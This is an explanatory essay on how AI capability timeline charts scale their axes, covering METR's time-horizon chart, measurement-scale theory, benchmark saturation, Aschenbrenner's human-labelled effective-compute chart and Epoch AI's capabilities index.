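# How AI capability timeline charts place models on human-equivalent and unlabelled scales

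## What a capability timeline chart plots

A capability timeline chart is a graph of progress in artificial intelligence. Each point represents one AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The point's horizontal position shows when the developer released the model, and its height shows how capable the model is. People draw these charts to find out how fast AI is improving, whether the pace has changed, and when models will be able to do some kind of human work. The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?*, an April 2026 feature in The Indian Express, researchers and Wall Street investors study METR's chart for signs that the boom is fading or speeding up.

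Capability timeline charts differ mostly in their vertical axis, the capability axis, because capability has no agreed units, unlike time. Some chart-makers mark this axis with human-equivalence labels, which are human levels such as "high schooler" or "expert". Others print an index number or no unit at all.

### The dates

A release date is easy to check, but it records when a company published a model, which can be well after the model was built. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its well-known chart, covers only public models, and not all of them. One 2026 version listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a measurement. METR tells readers, "You shouldn't treat our reporting as a complete record of the most capable models."

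Unreleased models can change the picture more. In November 2026 METR published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that METR had found three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but argues that this reading fails once the internal models are included. The title of a chart that plots only public releases should therefore include the word "public".

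### What the height can stand for

Some charts plot an input, usually training computation, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a plain count, but a model's capabilities can grow at a different rate. In the Anthropic investigation, an index of test scores had risen an estimated 1.9 times faster since October 2025 than before, while METR was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. A chart of training computation might therefore not have shown the acceleration at all.

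Other charts plot a measured result, usually from a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, and the score is typically the percentage of tasks a model gets right. METR's chart instead plots a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

On the remaining charts, the chart-maker judges how high to place each model after using it or reading about it. This judgement can account for things that no test covers, but readers cannot recompute it, and two careful people may draw different curves for the same models.

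### Which comparisons a scale permits

The kind of scale determines what a reader may conclude from two heights on the chart. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification of scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946). He sorted them by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

Places in a race form an ordinal scale. First place beat second, but the gap could be a hundredth of a second or ten minutes. Because only the order carries information, replacing 1, 2, 3 with 1, 10, 500 would lose nothing. A change like this, which keeps the order of the points but not necessarily the size of the gaps, is called a monotonic transformation. An ordinal capability axis likewise shows which of two models is better, but not by how much.

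Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, in which equal steps stand for equal differences. If a capability axis were an interval scale, it would be meaningful to call one jump bigger than last year's. Multiples would not be meaningful, because the zero is arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. Calling one model "twice as capable" as another would require a ratio scale like Kelvin, which starts at absolute zero. In kelvins, the two objects are at about 333 and 303, a difference of about a tenth.

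Stevens also gives a test that applies to any chart. A scale is not a ratio scale if it still works after one adds a constant to every value, and it is not even an interval scale if it still works after one squares the values. Many capability axes are not interval scales by this test, because only the order of the heights can be verified. Stevens did not want to ban averages and similar arithmetic on ordinal data, which had often led to fruitful results in psychology, but he advised caution with the conclusions.

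### One set of results, three shapes

Suppose a test has 100 tasks, sorted by how long each takes a skilled person, and that time doubles every ten tasks. Suppose also that four models come out six months apart, and each solves every task up to a certain length and none that are longer.

| Model | Month of release | Tasks solved, of 100 | Longest task solved | Score after the authors add 100 tasks |
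|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 15 minutes | 10% |
| B | 6 | 40 | 1 hour | 20% |
| C | 12 | 60 | 4 hours | 30% |
| D | 18 | 80 | 16 hours | 90% |

All three charts show the same models in the same order, but the vertical axis changes how their progress looks. With tasks solved on the axis, the points lie on a straight line and progress looks steady. With hours on the axis, the line rises sharply at the end, because the step from C to D is 12 hours, three times the height C had reached. The last column shows what happens if the test gains another 100 tasks, each between 4 and 16 hours long. Progress then looks slow for a year before a large jump.

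On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal factors rather than equal amounts, so the step from 15 minutes to 1 hour is as tall as the step from 4 hours to 16. The gridlines often mark orders of magnitude (factors of ten). METR's chart usually uses a logarithmic axis, and a straight line on it means exponential growth, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. Lee gives figures of 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On an ordinary axis tall enough to put Opus 4.6 at 12 centimetres, GPT-4 would sit less than a millimetre above the bottom.

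Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales, such as time in hours. This rules out an index with an arbitrary zero, because moving the zero changes the shape of the logarithmic curve.

None of this establishes which chart shows the true pace. The test results support the claim that D handles tasks four times as long as C's, measured in hours. Concluding that D is four times as capable requires assuming that ability grows in proportion to task length, which the results cannot confirm.

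### Why benchmark scores stretch and squeeze

A benchmark puts models in roughly the right order but distorts the distances between them. It stretches whatever range of ability happens to have many tasks, much as a Mercator map keeps north above south but enlarges everything near the poles, so that Greenland looks about as large as Africa. Cartographers can undo the map's distortion because they know its formula, but nobody knows the corresponding formula for a benchmark.

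FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, with 300 in its original three tiers. A model that solves half of them is probably better at mathematics than one that solves a third, but it is not halfway to automating mathematics. If a new model gains 20 percentage points, or 60 problems, its developer may have found a way of training that improves mathematical ability in general, or the model may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score is the same in both cases, so the only way to tell them apart is to look at which problems the model solved. If one model leads on the original tiers and another leads on the harder fourth tier, which was added later, it is also unclear which is better at mathematics.

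People write new benchmarks largely to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the benchmarks tend to share distortions. Pooling twenty benchmarks with the same distortion may therefore provide only as much information as three independent observations. This is one of the main criticisms of capability indices.

Some measures have more natural units:

- the length of the tasks a model can complete, in human working time
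- uplift, meaning how many times faster people work with AI than without it
- the number of steps ahead that an AI agent can reliably plan
- the amount of text a model can take in at once
- the money an agent earns

Games and forecasting contests also have their own units, such as the Elo rating in chess, which translates into chances of winning. These units are clearly defined but narrow. Another option is to sample tasks carefully from real work, so that each percentage point at least represents a similar share of that work. A natural unit makes a number easier to interpret, but the number still does not measure overall ability, since a model that earns twice as much is not necessarily twice as skilled.

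### Saturation

Percentage scores can't exceed 100, so a line of benchmark scores has to flatten near the top even if the models keep improving. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer reliably separate the best models and are close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the best models bunch together at a low score, the benchmark has stagnated, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Neither saturation nor stagnation depends on human performance, so models can pass the human score and still differ measurably from one another.

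To put a number on saturation, Akhtar and colleagues take the gap between the best and the fifth-best score and divide it by the statistical uncertainty of that gap. Calling the result $R$, they define the index as

$$S = e^{-R^2}$$

which approaches 1 as the gap sinks into the noise. By this index 29 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were highly saturated (0.7 or more). Keeping the test questions secret made no measurable difference.

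The count of 29 depends on how the index calculates uncertainty. The calculation uses the square root of the number of test questions instead of the full number, so that very large tests do not dominate. For a test of 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 92%, the square root gives a high index of 0.86, while the full number gives a low one of 0.05. In the paper's own check, switching to the full number left only 18% of benchmarks in the same category, though the ranking of benchmarks from least to most saturated barely changed.

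Developers respond to saturation by changing tests. Several leading models have passed 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, though it adds that a company may also drop a test because of cost or marketing. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* observes that scores on the harder replacement are not comparable with the old ones, so they can't form one long trend line.

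METR's chart reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, and its estimate of 12 hours came with a range from 5 to 66. The model was clearly better than its predecessors but, as Lee writes, it was hard to tell by how much. METR has since added much longer tasks. Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled METR's November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the rest of the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

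### From the score to the ability people care about

Reading ability off a chart takes two inferences, one from the score to the skill the test is meant to measure, and one from that skill to whatever the reader wants to know about. Scores can support a ranking even when both inferences are rough, but estimating the size of a difference requires both to be very precise. For example, marks on a written driving test are evidence of how well a candidate knows the rules of the road, which is related to driving safely. A candidate with 48 marks out of 50 probably knows the rules better than one with 40 and, less certainly, drives better, but the marks don't show how much safer the first candidate is.

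Psychologists say a test has construct validity when it measures what it is meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the construct validity of language-model benchmarks in 445 conference articles, and warn that where it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested construct validity by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks and comparing the rankings. If reasoning tests measure reasoning and knowledge tests measure knowledge, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do, but often they did not. Rankings by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, were closer to rankings on reasoning tests than to rankings on other bias tests. In one comparison across several subjects, a shared answer and scoring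 format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

Desai and colleagues did not control for a general ability that may raise a model's scores on every test, so their result does not show that the tests are worthless. If most capability tests rank the models alike, a single axis on a chart is a reasonable summary of the ranking, but there is little justification for labelling it "reasoning".

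Benchmarks favour tasks that are self-contained and easy to mark, while office work involves other people, shifting goals and results that colleagues may judge differently. METR's November 2026 update included some tasks closer to office work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. In the same update, performance on some tasks with checkable answers kept growing exponentially, so the length of task a model can finish is at best partial evidence of how well it can choose what to work on.

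### The chart-maker's decisions

The chart-maker first chooses whether the axis measures an input, a result or a judgement. This choice determines whether the scale ranks the models, has equal intervals or allows comparisons by multiples, and therefore which claims the chart can support. The chart-maker then decides which models to include, whether to count internal models, and how wide to draw the uncertainty around each point. A human reference is optional, but anyone who adds one has to specify which people it represents and give evidence for its height. A trend line comes after these choices, and its slope measures the pace of progress only if equal steps on the axis represent equal gains in ability. The last choice is the end point, the height at which the chart-maker expects something to happen, such as AI systems taking over the work of AI researchers. The end point needs its own evidence,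 since the trend line gives at most a date for reaching that height.

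## Human labels placed on a chart by judgement

The best-known chart with human-equivalence labels appeared in June 2024 in *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay on where AI was heading. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and wrote that this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". By AGI he means an AI system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

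The chart's left axis shows effective compute on a logarithmic scale, and its right axis shows human levels. "Preschooler" is at the height of GPT-2 (2019), "elementary schooler" at GPT-3 (2020) and "smart high schooler" at GPT-4 (2023). An automated AI researcher appears further up the same line, in 2027. A reader who accepts the left axis and the three lower labels only has to follow the line to reach the fourth.

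### Counting the orders of magnitude

Effective compute is training computation adjusted upwards for better algorithms. If a new training method reaches the same performance with a tenth of the arithmetic, a model trained that way gets credit for ten times the computation its developer actually used. Writing $C$ for the number of arithmetic operations in training and $A$ for the saving from better algorithms,

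$$\log_{10} C_{\text{eff}} = \log_{10} C + \log_{10} A$$

so Aschenbrenner can simply add up the orders of magnitude (OOMs) from the two sources. $C$ is a count, but $A$ is an estimate that depends on which performance one holds fixed, and AI companies no longer publish much of the data it requires. These are his figures:

| | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training computation | 3.5 to 4 OOMs | 2 to 3 OOMs |
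| Algorithms | 1 to 2 OOMs | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 OOMs | 3 to 6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from base model to chatbot, no total | from chatbot to agent, no total |

The sums are correct, and the computation figures for past models come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch estimates that GPT-2 took about $4 \times 10^{21}$ operations and GPT-4 between $8 \times 10^{24}$ and $4 \times 10^{25}$. By these estimates, GPT-4 used 2,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-2, or 3.3 to 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure.

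The forecast for the second period is a bit generous. Aschenbrenner gives a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year for computation and another 0.5 for algorithms. Over four years that makes 4 OOMs, a factor of 10,000, but his headline figure is 100,000, or 5 OOMs. Reaching 5 OOMs requires either assuming the largest computing cluster he considers or counting about five years, from when GPT-4 finished its main training in 2022. At the bottom of his range, 3 OOMs, the second jump would be only half to two-thirds the size of the first, so the two jumps may not be equal even on the left axis.

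The last row of the table, "unhobbling", matters more. Aschenbrenner uses the word for fixing the ways in which a trained model fails to use what it has learned. Developers can do this by training the model on human ratings of its answers, letting it reason step by step before answering, or giving it tools such as a web browser. He cites estimates that step-by-step reasoning is equivalent to a more than tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems, and that techniques of this kind are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase on many benchmarks. But he finds it hard to put all of these gains on one scale, and unhobbling is marked "not pictured" in the chart's caption.

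Aschenbrenner's chart leaves out large improvements made after a base model is trained, as one of his own examples shows. On a set of tasks from METR, the GPT-4 base model succeeded 5% of the time, the version OpenAI released 20%, and later versions with better training and tools nearly 40%. All three have the same height on the chart because they share a base model. The top label depends most on these improvements, which he calls "unhobbling", since he expects a "drop-in remote worker" that can work alone for weeks to finish a project. Based on an experiment with the board game Hex, he thinks getting models to use 10,000 times more computation while thinking might be worth about 3 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of training compute. If that is right, this one improvement, which the chart leaves out, could matter more than half as much as everything the chart includes.

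### From effective compute to a human level

None of this arithmetic produces an AI researcher. To get there, the chart needs one more premise, which is that an equal rise in effective compute brings an equal rise on the human ladder. Let $x$ be the logarithm of effective compute and $h(x)$ the human level of a model trained with that much. If about 5 OOMs separate GPT-2 from GPT-4, the premise is

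$$h(x_{\text{GPT-4}} + 5) - h(x_{\text{GPT-4}}) \approx h(x_{\text{GPT-4}}) - h(x_{\text{GPT-2}})$$

Subtracting levels makes sense only on an interval scale, and the ladder is ordinal. Someone could place the automated researcher 2 or 15 OOMs above GPT-4 without contradicting any of the three lower labels. Aschenbrenner chose the height of the fourth label, so the straight line carries no information about when models will reach it.

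Age is the obvious unit, and Aschenbrenner hints at it when he writes that AI is progressing at roughly three times the pace of child development. If the preschooler is 4 and the smart high schooler is 17, then 5 OOMs correspond to 13 years, and another 5 would bring the model to 30. Most 30-year-olds cannot do AI research, and those who can have usually spent years studying for it.

Early intelligence tests used a similar unit called mental age, meaning the age at which an average child gets the same score. It works tolerably for children because they pick up skills in roughly the same order, but it works poorly for adults because scores stop rising with age. Language models do not pick up skills in the order children do. Unlike any preschooler, GPT-2 could write a semi-coherent paragraph about the American Civil War, but it could barely count to five, which many preschoolers can do.

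Aschenbrenner's main support for the premise is that models have improved very regularly with scale. The regularity is real, but it concerns a different quantity. A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text, and researchers have found that it falls roughly as

$$L = E + k\,C_{\text{eff}}^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a floor that no model can get below, and $k$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to data. Each OOM shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by the same proportion. If the proportion were 10%, five OOMs would remove 41% of that part, and the next five would remove 41% of what was left. Nothing in the formula mentions schoolchildren, so someone has to supply the link from loss to ability separately.

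It is hard to know in advance which capabilities will appear at a given loss. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on the company's internal test text, GPT-4 had about 0.91, and later OpenAI models have gone below 0.8. These later models have what the company calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and the post's author, writes that it was not at all clear beforehand that those capabilities would appear at those losses.

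Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates how far extra effective compute moves a model up the range of human scores. Its unit is the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around the average. On exams with a known human spread, GPT-4 did about one standard deviation better than GPT-3.5, and it had perhaps 1 to 1.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more effective compute. That suggests around one standard deviation per OOM, "with big error bars". At that rate, 5 OOMs would move a model up by five standard deviations. If human scores follow a bell curve, only about one person in 3.5 million is that far above average.

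This is a much better argument for a large jump than the school ladder, because another researcher could repeat it with other models and exams. It still relies mainly on one pair of models. The rate also comes from the range where most people score, and there are almost no people to compare with five standard deviations up.

A second attempt, *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)*, relates training computation to METR's time horizon. The fivefold figure comes from a wider set of models than OpenAI's GPT series. Within that series alone, the fit was much better, though it used only four data points, and ten times the computation went with tasks about 3.2 times as long. At that rate, a thousand times the computation would lengthen GPT-4's horizon from 4 minutes to a little over 2 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, so computation alone probably doesn't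 account for the progress since GPT-4.

### Earlier charts with brains on the axis

Charts like Aschenbrenner's are older than language models. The roboticist Hans Moravec plotted how much computing power a fixed sum of money could buy and marked the axis with animal and human brains. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later drew similar curves that rose past the levels of an insect brain, a mouse brain and a human brain to that of all human brains combined.

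Moravec explained his human mark in *When Will Computer Hardware Match the Human Brain?* (1998). The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times the size of the retina, which gives $10^{14}$ instructions a second for the whole brain. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil scaled up from models of particular brain regions, including those that process sound, and settled on $10^{16}$.

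On a curve that doubles every year or so, a factor of 100 between two estimates moves the crossing date by less than a decade. The marks were also derived in steps that a neuroscientist could dispute, while the label "smart high schooler" has no such derivation. But they marked only the hardware a brain's work might need, and hardware is useless without the right program. Single data-centre chips passed Moravec's figure in the late 2010s, when the leading language model was GPT-2.

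### Do the labels fit the models?

Aschenbrenner admits that comparing AI with human intelligence is "difficult and flawed". He placed the labels by judgement, and his standard changes as the labels get higher. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, he asks which of their feats would have been impressive in a child. The GPT-2 examples were the best of several tries, and he mentions that its summaries of articles barely beat picking three sentences at random. For GPT-4, he uses exam results, on which it beat the vast majority of high schoolers. The top label refers to doing a job. Meeting one standard doesn't guarantee meeting the next, so the distance between two labels partly reflects the change of standard.

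Even a consistent standard would give different labels on different tests. Aschenbrenner discusses at length MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems. In its creators' tests, a computer science PhD student who did not especially like mathematics scored about 40%, and a three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best models reached 50% by mid-2022, so on this test AI had overtaken the PhD student while the chart's line was still below "smart high schooler". These human scores come from only two people, but the chart's labels have no reference population at all.

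Gary Marcus (2024), in *AGI by 2027?*, criticized the chart the day after it came out. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, wrote that GPT-4 does some things better than a smart high schooler and some worse, and very few reliably. He wouldn't hire it for most jobs that high schoolers do, such as lifeguarding or working in a grocery store, even if it had a robot body. These examples are a little unfair to Aschenbrenner, who sets robotics aside and is concerned with work done at a computer. Marcus's point about reliability does apply to that work, as does his observation that some high schoolers do original science projects and GPT-4 did not.

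Marcus's main objection is to the double axis, which he says "presupposes its own conclusion". He is right, because printing the two scales side by side assumes the relation between them that the chart is supposed to establish. He goes too far when he calls every data point imaginary, since only the human levels have no measurement behind them. The computation figures are estimates of something that happened.

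In *AI Timelines and National Security*, written for the legal and security site Lawfare, Trent Kannegieter (2024) argued that a shared axis hides the differences between human and machine abilities. A typical high schooler can't write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, but you can trust one not to invent court cases for a legal brief. Kannegieter added that if models matched high schoolers, they would already be doing far more of the jobs high schoolers do. That inference is weaker because employers take time to adopt anything new, but it can at least be checked by observation.

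Aschenbrenner grants that GPT-4 is uneven but attributes most of its failures to hobbling, with the raw intelligence "(mostly) there". This protects the label from almost any evidence, because success at something high schoolers can do supports it, while failure can be blamed on hobbling. The label then describes a hypothetical GPT-4 with everything fixed, not the one OpenAI released. Even that version could be tested, but only if someone said beforehand which fixes count and how well GPT-4 should do with them.

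The lower labels also leave out learning, because they are based only on what a child and a model can do at one moment. A preschooler can't do much yet, but constantly picks up new games, tools and social rules, and may become an AI researcher by continuing to learn. GPT-2 had no comparable ability to learn after its training ended. Learning becomes essential at the top of the chart, because a researcher has to learn from recent experiments to be useful.

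### Curves of intelligence without a unit

Some charts leave out the compute axis. They show a line labelled "intelligence" rising over time, past one or two animals and then humans, before shooting upwards. The writer Tim Urban drew one of the most widely shared versions. The intelligence axis has no unit and there is usually no data, so whoever draws the chart chooses both the height of the human mark and the steepness of the curve. Rescaling the axis while keeping the same order could straighten the curve without losing any information.

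In *Let's stop making "Intelligence scale" graphs with humans and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Expertium (2025) goes further and argues that no such chart could be coherent. The post describes asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a text of exactly 269 words and getting 401. The same model could write Python and speak dozens of languages, but it needed hundreds of hours to finish a Pokémon game. Expertium could not imagine any upbringing that would produce a person with that mix of abilities, and concluded that humans and AI do not fit on a single one-dimensional scale.

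The word-count example became outdated when one commenter tried the task on OpenAI's o3 and got exactly 269 words. Another pointed out that models read and write in tokens, chunks of text that don't line up with words, so the request resembles asking a person to speak until they have used 269 words beginning with T. But the argument requires only that a model be well ahead of people at some things and well behind at others, a pattern known as a jagged profile.

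A small example shows what a jagged profile does to the human mark. Say people score 50 on each of two abilities, and a model scores 90 on the first and 20 on the second. If the first ability gets a weight of $w$ in the overall score and the second gets $1-w$, the model comes out ahead when

$$90w + 20(1-w) > 50$$

which means when $w$ is above about 0.43. Someone who cares mostly about the first ability will put the model above the human line, someone who cares mostly about the second will put it below, and the test results can't settle which of them is right. Commenters noted that animals raise the same problem. A chimpanzee would probably beat most people at choosing a route through the treetops, yet these charts place chimpanzees below humans without a second thought.

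Once a model is better than people at both abilities, the weights stop mattering, because every choice of weights ranks it higher. One commenter defended the curves on roughly these grounds. He expected AI to go from worse than humans at almost everything to better at almost everything in under five years, and thought a single line described such a short crossing well enough. Expertium disagreed even on that assumption. The defence seems reasonable for a chart meant only to show that AI may soon pass humans at almost everything, but it fails for a chart that dates the crossing or places today's models just below the human mark, because those claims concern the period when a model's position relative to humans still depends on the weights.

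### How the 2024 forecast has fared

Aschenbrenner's chart has one clear advantage over a curve without units: it specifies a quantity, a level and a year, so other people can check it against what happened. Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quotes The New Yorker's verdict that several of Aschenbrenner's predictions had come true by November 2026, including that AI would outperform even PhDs at intellectual tasks and that spending on AI infrastructure would rival the US defence budget. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), which its author wrote partly with AI, graded eight major predictions in June. It rated three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open-source models would fade), two as open and two as too early to grade.

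Aschenbrenner predicted the direction and rough speed of progress much better than critics who expected a stall. Marcus wrote in 2024 that progress was already behind the curve, and Kannegieter wrote that language models can't reason. Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's letter is wacky—and important* mentions that a researcher at Anthropic announced in November 2026 that he had used Claude to solve the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

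Progress took a different route from the one on the chart, though. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, the training computation of leading models grew more slowly than one might have expected, because companies had found they gained more from the later stages of training. OpenAI's loss figures fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. He infers that OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later training and the shift to models that reason before answering. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz adds that a change in how the models split text into tokens may have distorted the comparison of loss figures.

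If he is right, most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from unhobbling, which the chart leaves out. Marcus had a point about the base models, but Aschenbrenner was still right that AI would keep improving quickly. A forecast can be roughly right even if its stated mechanism contributed little to the result, which is a reason not to extend the same line to 2030.

It is too early to assess the fourth label, because its deadline is the end of 2027. The chart is little help in judging whether models are on schedule. December 2026 is nearly four-fifths of the way from GPT-4's release to that deadline, so the line puts current models about four-fifths of the way from a smart high schooler to an automated AI researcher. It is hard to think of an observation that would confirm or refute this. The essay's text is more useful, because its forecast that machines would "outpace many college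 graduates" by 2025 or 2026, quoted in The Free Press' *Who Should Control AI's Most Dangerous Secrets?*, can at least be tested on a chosen set of tasks. The Riemann proof also shows that a single ladder doesn't fit every ability, because AI can now contribute to mathematical results far beyond nearly every human expert, while the automated AI researcher at the top of the ladder has not arrived.

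*AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in a letter to investors in late November 2026, Aschenbrenner's fund projects that Claude will fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* gives his date for AGI as 2027 to 2028, so it has slipped by a year at most. He has a stake in the forecast, since Anthropic is one of his fund's largest bets and he is married to the chief of staff of its chief executive. But Anthropic could try to measure the share of its research work that Claude has automated, and the new forecast doesn't rely on a label such as "schoolchild" on the axis.

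## Placing models on an index that has no natural unit

Epoch AI, which supplied the computation figures for Aschenbrenner's chart, also publishes its own timeline chart, without human labels. The capability axis shows the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that summarizes a model's results on many benchmarks. The index draws on 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and the code is public, so anyone can recompute a model's height on the chart, which nobody could do for the label "smart high schooler". The distances between the heights are harder to interpret.

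*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index, which was designed to compare models across several years. A single benchmark usually saturates too soon for this. Hard benchmarks are poor at distinguishing older models, since a weak model and a very weak one both score 0% on FrontierMath.

### Linking tests through shared models

The method gives every model one number and every benchmark two, and relates them to the scores with this formula:

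$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, the number that ends up on the chart.
- $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, on the same scale as capability.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1.

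A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, because $\sigma(0) = 0.5$. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where puzzles and players can be rated on the same scale.

Suppose a benchmark called Easy has a slope of 1, and its difficulty is set as zero on the scale. Model A scores 27% on Easy. Since $\sigma(-1)$ is about 0.27, A is 1 unit below Easy. Model B scores 88%, and $\sigma(2)$ is about 0.88, so B is 2 units above Easy and 3 units above A.

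B also takes Hard and scores 27%, so Hard must be 1 unit above B, at 3. Model C takes only Hard and scores 50%, which puts C at 3 as well. A and C are therefore 4 units apart, although they never took the same test. The formula predicts that C would score about 95% on Easy and A about 2% on Hard.

B is the only link between the two tests, so an odd result for B would misplace C too. If B had scored 73% on Hard because its developer had trained it on similar questions, Hard's estimated difficulty would be 1 instead of 3. The gap between A and C would shrink from 4 units to 2, even though neither model had changed.

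Real benchmarks also have different slopes, which the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains by how widely their questions vary in difficulty. A benchmark with a thousand questions of about the same difficulty separates models sharply near that level and hardly at all elsewhere. If the same number of questions vary widely in difficulty, the benchmark covers a wider range but has few questions at each level, so its results are noisier.

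Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% therefore takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

### Fitting hundreds of numbers at once

Real scores never agree as neatly as in the example, so the method searches for the numbers that best fit all of them. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible pairings of a model with a benchmark. They used these scores to estimate a capability for each model and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. They fixed two of these numbers in advance, which left 253 to estimate.

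Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts them to make

$$\sum_{m,b}\big(\text{observed score} - \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))\big)^2$$

as small as possible, along with a small penalty that discourages extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, since these models do little to link the tests together. The fit doesn't use release dates or training computation, so nothing in it forces the line on the finished chart to rise steadily.

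The approach adapts item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed to compare students who took different exams. IRT normally works with each student's answer to each question. Ho and colleagues instead used each model's average score on a whole benchmark, because nothing more detailed is available for many benchmarks. This lets them include more benchmarks, but it makes each one's weight somewhat arbitrary. If someone split a benchmark into two similar halves and entered both, that benchmark would count about twice as much.

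In November 2026 Epoch replaced the least-squares fit with a Bayesian one, which produces a range of plausible values for every number instead of a single best value. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says Epoch made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to appear on the index.

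The new fit uses a probability distribution that can't produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch first changes 100% to 99.9% and 0% to 0.1%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, pointed out that the results depend on this step. A perfect score shows that a model is well above the benchmark but not how far, so the choice of replacement value might affect the model's estimated position. With a slope of 1, a score of 99.9% puts a model 6.9 units above the benchmark, and 99.99% puts it 9.2 units above.

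### Choosing the zero and the unit

The scores alone can't determine the scale. If Epoch added 5 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences between them would stay the same, and so would every predicted score. If it doubled all the capabilities and difficulties and halved all the slopes, the predictions wouldn't change either. Epoch therefore has to choose a zero and a unit, as Celsius did when he picked two fixed points for his thermometer.

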